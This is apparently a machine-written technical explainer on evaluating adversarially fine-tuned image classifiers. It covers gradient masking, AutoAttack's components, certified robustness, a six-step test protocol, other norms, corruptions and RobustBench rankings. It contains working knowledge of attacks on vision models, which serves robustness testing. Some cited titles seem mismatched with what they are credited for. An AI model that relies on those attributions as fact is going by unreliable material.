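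A stronger anchor preserves more clean accuracy but reduces robustness. When Kira and colleagues doubled the anchor's weight on SuperVLAD, the loss of clean accuracy in validation shrank from 4.6 to 3.7 points, and robust recall fell from 47.3 to 44.3.

Combining an anchor with a loss on labels seems to recover much of the lost robustness. Cui, Guan and Zhang trained the ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with the TeCoA loss plus a penalty on feature changes much like FARE's. The model reached 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE and 49.2% and 26.3% for TeCoA. The methods used different training settings, so the combination may not account for all of the improvement. TRAG's more elaborate penalty added less than a point to either figure.

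## Testing the fine-tuned classifier

Adversarial fine-tuning has worked on an image if the decision boundary no longer passes through that image's perturbation set. A tester can't check this by trying every allowed change, because at ε = 8/255 each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to about 10^3780 variants. The tester has to search for a harmful perturbation or prove that none exists.

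### What an attack can establish

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations. Further searching can only lower the measurement, since one harmful perturbation is enough to show that the classifier is not robust on that image.

In a small example from RobustBench's documentation, Croce and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50 images. It labels 46 correctly when they are clean, 29 under a simple PGD attack, and 26 under two stronger attacks. The stronger attacks lower the same classifier's measured robust accuracy from 58% to 52%.

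Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the upper bound to save computation. They first test a new model with 4,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass. If its score is below the score an older model got after 12,000 queries, they reject it. This works if the older model's score is close to its true value, but that score is an upper bound too.

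### Gradient masking

Some classifiers survive PGD because their gradients are useless to the attacker, although harmful perturbations are still there. This is gradient masking. The simplest case comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes

Here z is a logit and p a probability. As the probability p_y of the correct class approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5 logits, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the decision boundary unchanged but lowers that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD then takes the sign of zero and doesn't change the input.

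Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 classifier because almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

Masking has other causes, such as rounding steps inside the network, random noise added at test time, or a loss surface so rugged that the local gradient doesn't help an attack find adversarial examples. Training can also produce masking by accident. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, FGSM fails on a network that PGD defeats easily.

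### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, combines four attacks that fail in different ways. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

| Attack | How it searches | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | A badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores logit scale | Vanishing gradients |
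| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest boundary point, much as DeepFool does | Dependence on searching at one fixed ε |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the output scores | Misleading gradients |

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack uses 5,000 queries. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point so far.

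The loss that ignores scale is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, DLR is −0.5. Multiplying them all by 100 still gives −0.5, so the trick that blinded PGD has no effect here.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in Croce and Hein's tests. Across 43 classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD lowered these to 54.0% and 48.5%. When they ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed for all but two, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. This is a good reason to be wary of results from PGD alone, including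 Jeddi and colleagues' PGD-20 figures.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. Scionis and colleagues built their own sets of attacks, which gave scores an average of 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's for ℓ2 perturbations on 13 models. For one ImageNet model, the score fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger than their attacks, so its ℓ∞ scores are probably harder to lower, at least for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

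### Proving robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search for an adversarial perturbation with a proof that no perturbation in the set can change the label. Images without a proof count as failures, even if they are robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a method certifies 40% of the test images and 52% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 52%.

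One kind of proof bounds how fast the logits can change as the input changes. Suppose the correct class leads by 3, and no perturbation of size r can reduce that lead by more than 20r. Then the label can't change for any r below 0.15. The method gets the 20 by bounding how much each layer can stretch its input and multiplying these bounds. The worst cases for different layers rarely coincide, so the product is usually too large and the certified radius too small. Training can keep the bounds low, but this restricts what the network can represent and tends to reduce clean accuracy.

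Randomised smoothing works differently. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 97.7% certifies a radius of 0.5. But noise of that size typically shifts each pixel value by dozens of its 255 steps, and a network that has to read such noisy pictures loses clean accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, and since p comes from a sample of noisy copies, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

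Covering the usual ℓ∞ set this way is much harder. The corners of the 8/255 cube are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the image, so even with σ = 0.5, p would have to be about 99.97%. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations. Adversarial fine-tuning provides no certificate, so its users mostly depend on attacks to test robustness.

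### A test protocol

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who advise testers to vary their attacks, adapt them to the defence and check that the attacks have converged. The order below puts the quick checks first and leaves the slower ones for models that pass.

1. Measure clean accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the same test images, which neither training nor checkpoint selection has used. A fall below the agreed limit ends the test. It also helps to count the changes in each direction. A net loss of 3 points could mean that 7% of the images are newly wrong and 4% newly right, which may matter to people who relied on the old answers.

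2. Run all four parts of AutoAttack at the target ε, with the network in test mode. A score far below the PGD score means that PGD was too weak. If Square Attack defeats many images that survived the other three, the gradients are probably misleading. Shortcuts can raise the score slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out FAB, and its scores were about half a point above RobustBench's.

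3. Measure robust accuracy at several values of ε, from zero to well beyond the target. A sudden drop just past the target means that the protection has little to spare. At the other end, accuracy has to collapse. With ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can't be right on more than 10% of a balanced test set. A higher score proves that the attack is failing. Expected robustness, the average over this curve, would hide both problems.

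4. Design an attack for this particular classifier. If the defence adds random noise, the attack should average gradients over many draws. If it has separate classes for perturbed images, the attack should look for an answer outside the correct pair. A large further drop in accuracy means that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness, and the lower score replaces the old one.

5. Break down clean and robust accuracy by class. Nine classes at 55% and one at 15% average 51%, which looks acceptable unless the weak class is the one an attacker cares about. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so differences of 2 or 3 points between classes may be chance.

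6. Repeat the fine-tuning with at least three random seeds and test each result. If the runs differ by 2 points, a 1-point gain from a new method is weak evidence. Repeating only the attack doesn't reveal this variation, because the network stays the same.

The size of the test set limits the precision of every check. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. The classifier in RobustBench's small example scored 52% on 50 images, but its full AutoAttack score is 59.53%.

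The choice of ε can change which model looks best. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their AutoAttack scores at ten ℓ2 radii, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ radius changed. A ranking at 4/255 is therefore a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who can use 8/255.

RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adapted attacks as complementary, and its goal is to report the lowest reliable score for each model. Results for MeanSparse, which modifies the internal features of an already trained robust network, may show why both kinds of attack are needed. Bunzel reports 75.28% for its largest CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack, enough for first place, while Croce and colleagues list it second with 73.10%. On ImageNet, they report 62.12% and 58.92%, respectively. A stronger external attack would explain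 both gaps.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a clean classifier with 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images. The company will accept a replacement with at least 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy at 8/255. Fine-tuning produces two candidates, A and B. These numbers are invented.

| Correct images remaining | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8,800 | 8,650 |
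| PGD-20 alone | 5,600 | 5,300 |
| After APGD with cross-entropy | 5,480 | 5,220 |
| After targeted APGD | 4,960 | 5,110 |
| After FAB | 4,940 | 5,105 |
| After Square Attack | 4,700 | 5,100 |

If the company tests only with PGD-20, both candidates pass and it chooses A, which is more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, A has 47% robust accuracy and fails, while B has 51% and passes. PGD-20 missed harmful perturbations on 900 images for A but only 200 for B.

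The intermediate rows help explain A's failure. Targeted APGD removes 520 images, which suggests that cross-entropy was a poor objective for the attack. Square Attack then removes another 240 without using gradients. An adapted attack might lower A's score further.

B passes only narrowly. With 10,000 images, chance alone could put its score anywhere from about 50% to 52%, and 51% is still an upper bound. The company should finish the remaining checks on B before using it, especially the adapted attack and the repeated runs.

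### Other norms

A classifier can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable to changes outside its perturbation set. An ℓ1 limit, for example, caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the 3,072 values from one extreme to the other, which the ℓ∞ limit doesn't allow.

Scionis and colleagues tested models under several norms. These are AutoAttack scores on 1,000 images, at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255, 3 and 40 for ImageNet:

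| Model and training norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, all three norms | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| ImageNet, a network by Singh and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 51.3% | 34.3% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, another network, ℓ∞ | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ has almost no protection against ℓ1 attacks, while the one trained on ℓ2 does fairly well under all three norms. The two ImageNet networks differ by only 6 points under the norm they were trained on, but by about 30 under the others. These models also differ in architecture and training method, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training norm, but it shows that an ℓ∞ score can't replace tests under the other norms.

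### Unforeseen attacks

Other attacks aren't defined by a norm. StAdv bends the image by moving pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts its colours. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and tested it against 12 kinds of attack. Its accuracy was 51.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 6.3% under StAdv. It classified only 1.3% of the images correctly under all 12.

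The obvious response is to fine-tune on each new attack as it appears, but this can undo earlier protection. Dai and colleagues reduce the damage with a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits h:

adversarial loss + λ · max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

They prove that the difference in average loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move the logits, plus a sampling term. The penalty directly restrains only the attacks used in training, so any benefit against an unseen attack has to come from the experiments. Here a WideResNet-28-10 trained on ℓ2 attacks, then spent ten epochs on StAdv alone:

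| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, no penalty | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Then StAdv, no penalty | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| ℓ2, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% |
| Then StAdv, with penalty | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% |

Training on StAdv lowered ℓ2 robustness by 24 points and clean accuracy by 10 without the penalty, compared with 8 and 2 points with it. The penalty also raised accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% before the network had trained on that attack. Even with the penalty, ℓ∞ robustness fell by 13 points during the StAdv stage, so every later test should include the earlier attacks.

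Dai and colleagues then added ℓ∞ and ReColor. Their best-balanced version kept training on the older attacks and sampled those with a high loss more often. It reached 87.6% clean accuracy and classified 34.9% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 29.4% without the penalty. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave 84.3% and 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning.

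These runs all started from an adversarially trained network. Someone with a clean classifier could use the method after a first round of adversarial fine-tuning, but the benefit might be larger or smaller.

### Blur, noise and fog

The classifier needs a separate test on images with ordinary defects. For example, Croce and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial fog, a clean classifier reached 74.4% accuracy, while three classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks reached 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog changes pixel values smoothly over large areas, and by far more than 8 steps.

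Adversarial training reportedly improves average accuracy across CIFAR-10 corruptions. One ℓ∞-trained network averages 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for a clean network, but it also has a larger architecture and more training data. On corrupted ImageNet images, an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-50-2 has lower accuracy (36.09%) than a clean ResNet-50 (39.48%).

Training on one corruption doesn't necessarily help with another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a clean ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures corrupted with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy ones hardly changed. Training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy pictures but not on blurred ones. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed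 about the same in both cases.

Gao and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but they did not use an attack to choose blur or noise that would cause mistakes. The small effect on clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the effect of worst-case training. The study also covers only two corruptions and 1,000 test images. It is still a useful warning against testing only on blur and assuming the classifier will also handle noise.

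Testing on more kinds of corruption gives a better idea of how the classifier will perform in real conditions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites evidence that robustness to artificial corruptions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data, but much more strongly when the test includes many kinds of corruption. The paper tests 11 kinds, including snow, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The test set for a camera system that will be used in fog should also include real photographs taken in fog.

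### Current benchmark results

In RobustBench's tables, as of May 2026, models from 2024 or earlier are still the most robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no entry from after 2024. The table lists the leaders and some lower-ranked models that bear on clean starts:

| Data and model | Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
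| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 6 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, DyART with WideResNet-28-10 | 18 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| ImageNet, MIMIR with Swin-L | 1 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 2 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 4 | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T with stem | 16 | 72.72% | 49.46% |

RobustBench's tables don't record starting weights, so they don't show whether either leading model started from clean pre-trained weights. The ConvNeXt-T from Singh and colleagues did start from clean weights, and DyART began with a short clean pre-training. The ConvNeXt-T is 10 points less robust than the ImageNet leader, but it is also a much smaller network, so the gap doesn't show how robust a model with a clean start can become.

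MixedNUTS instead combines the outputs of a clean classifier and a robust one, with no further training. On CIFAR-100, it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust model. However, it has to run two large networks on every image.

Small differences in rank mean little because the ImageNet scores come from only 5,000 images, and MIMIR's lead over the next model is six images. Three of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models also reuse the weights of a Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L already on the list, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).
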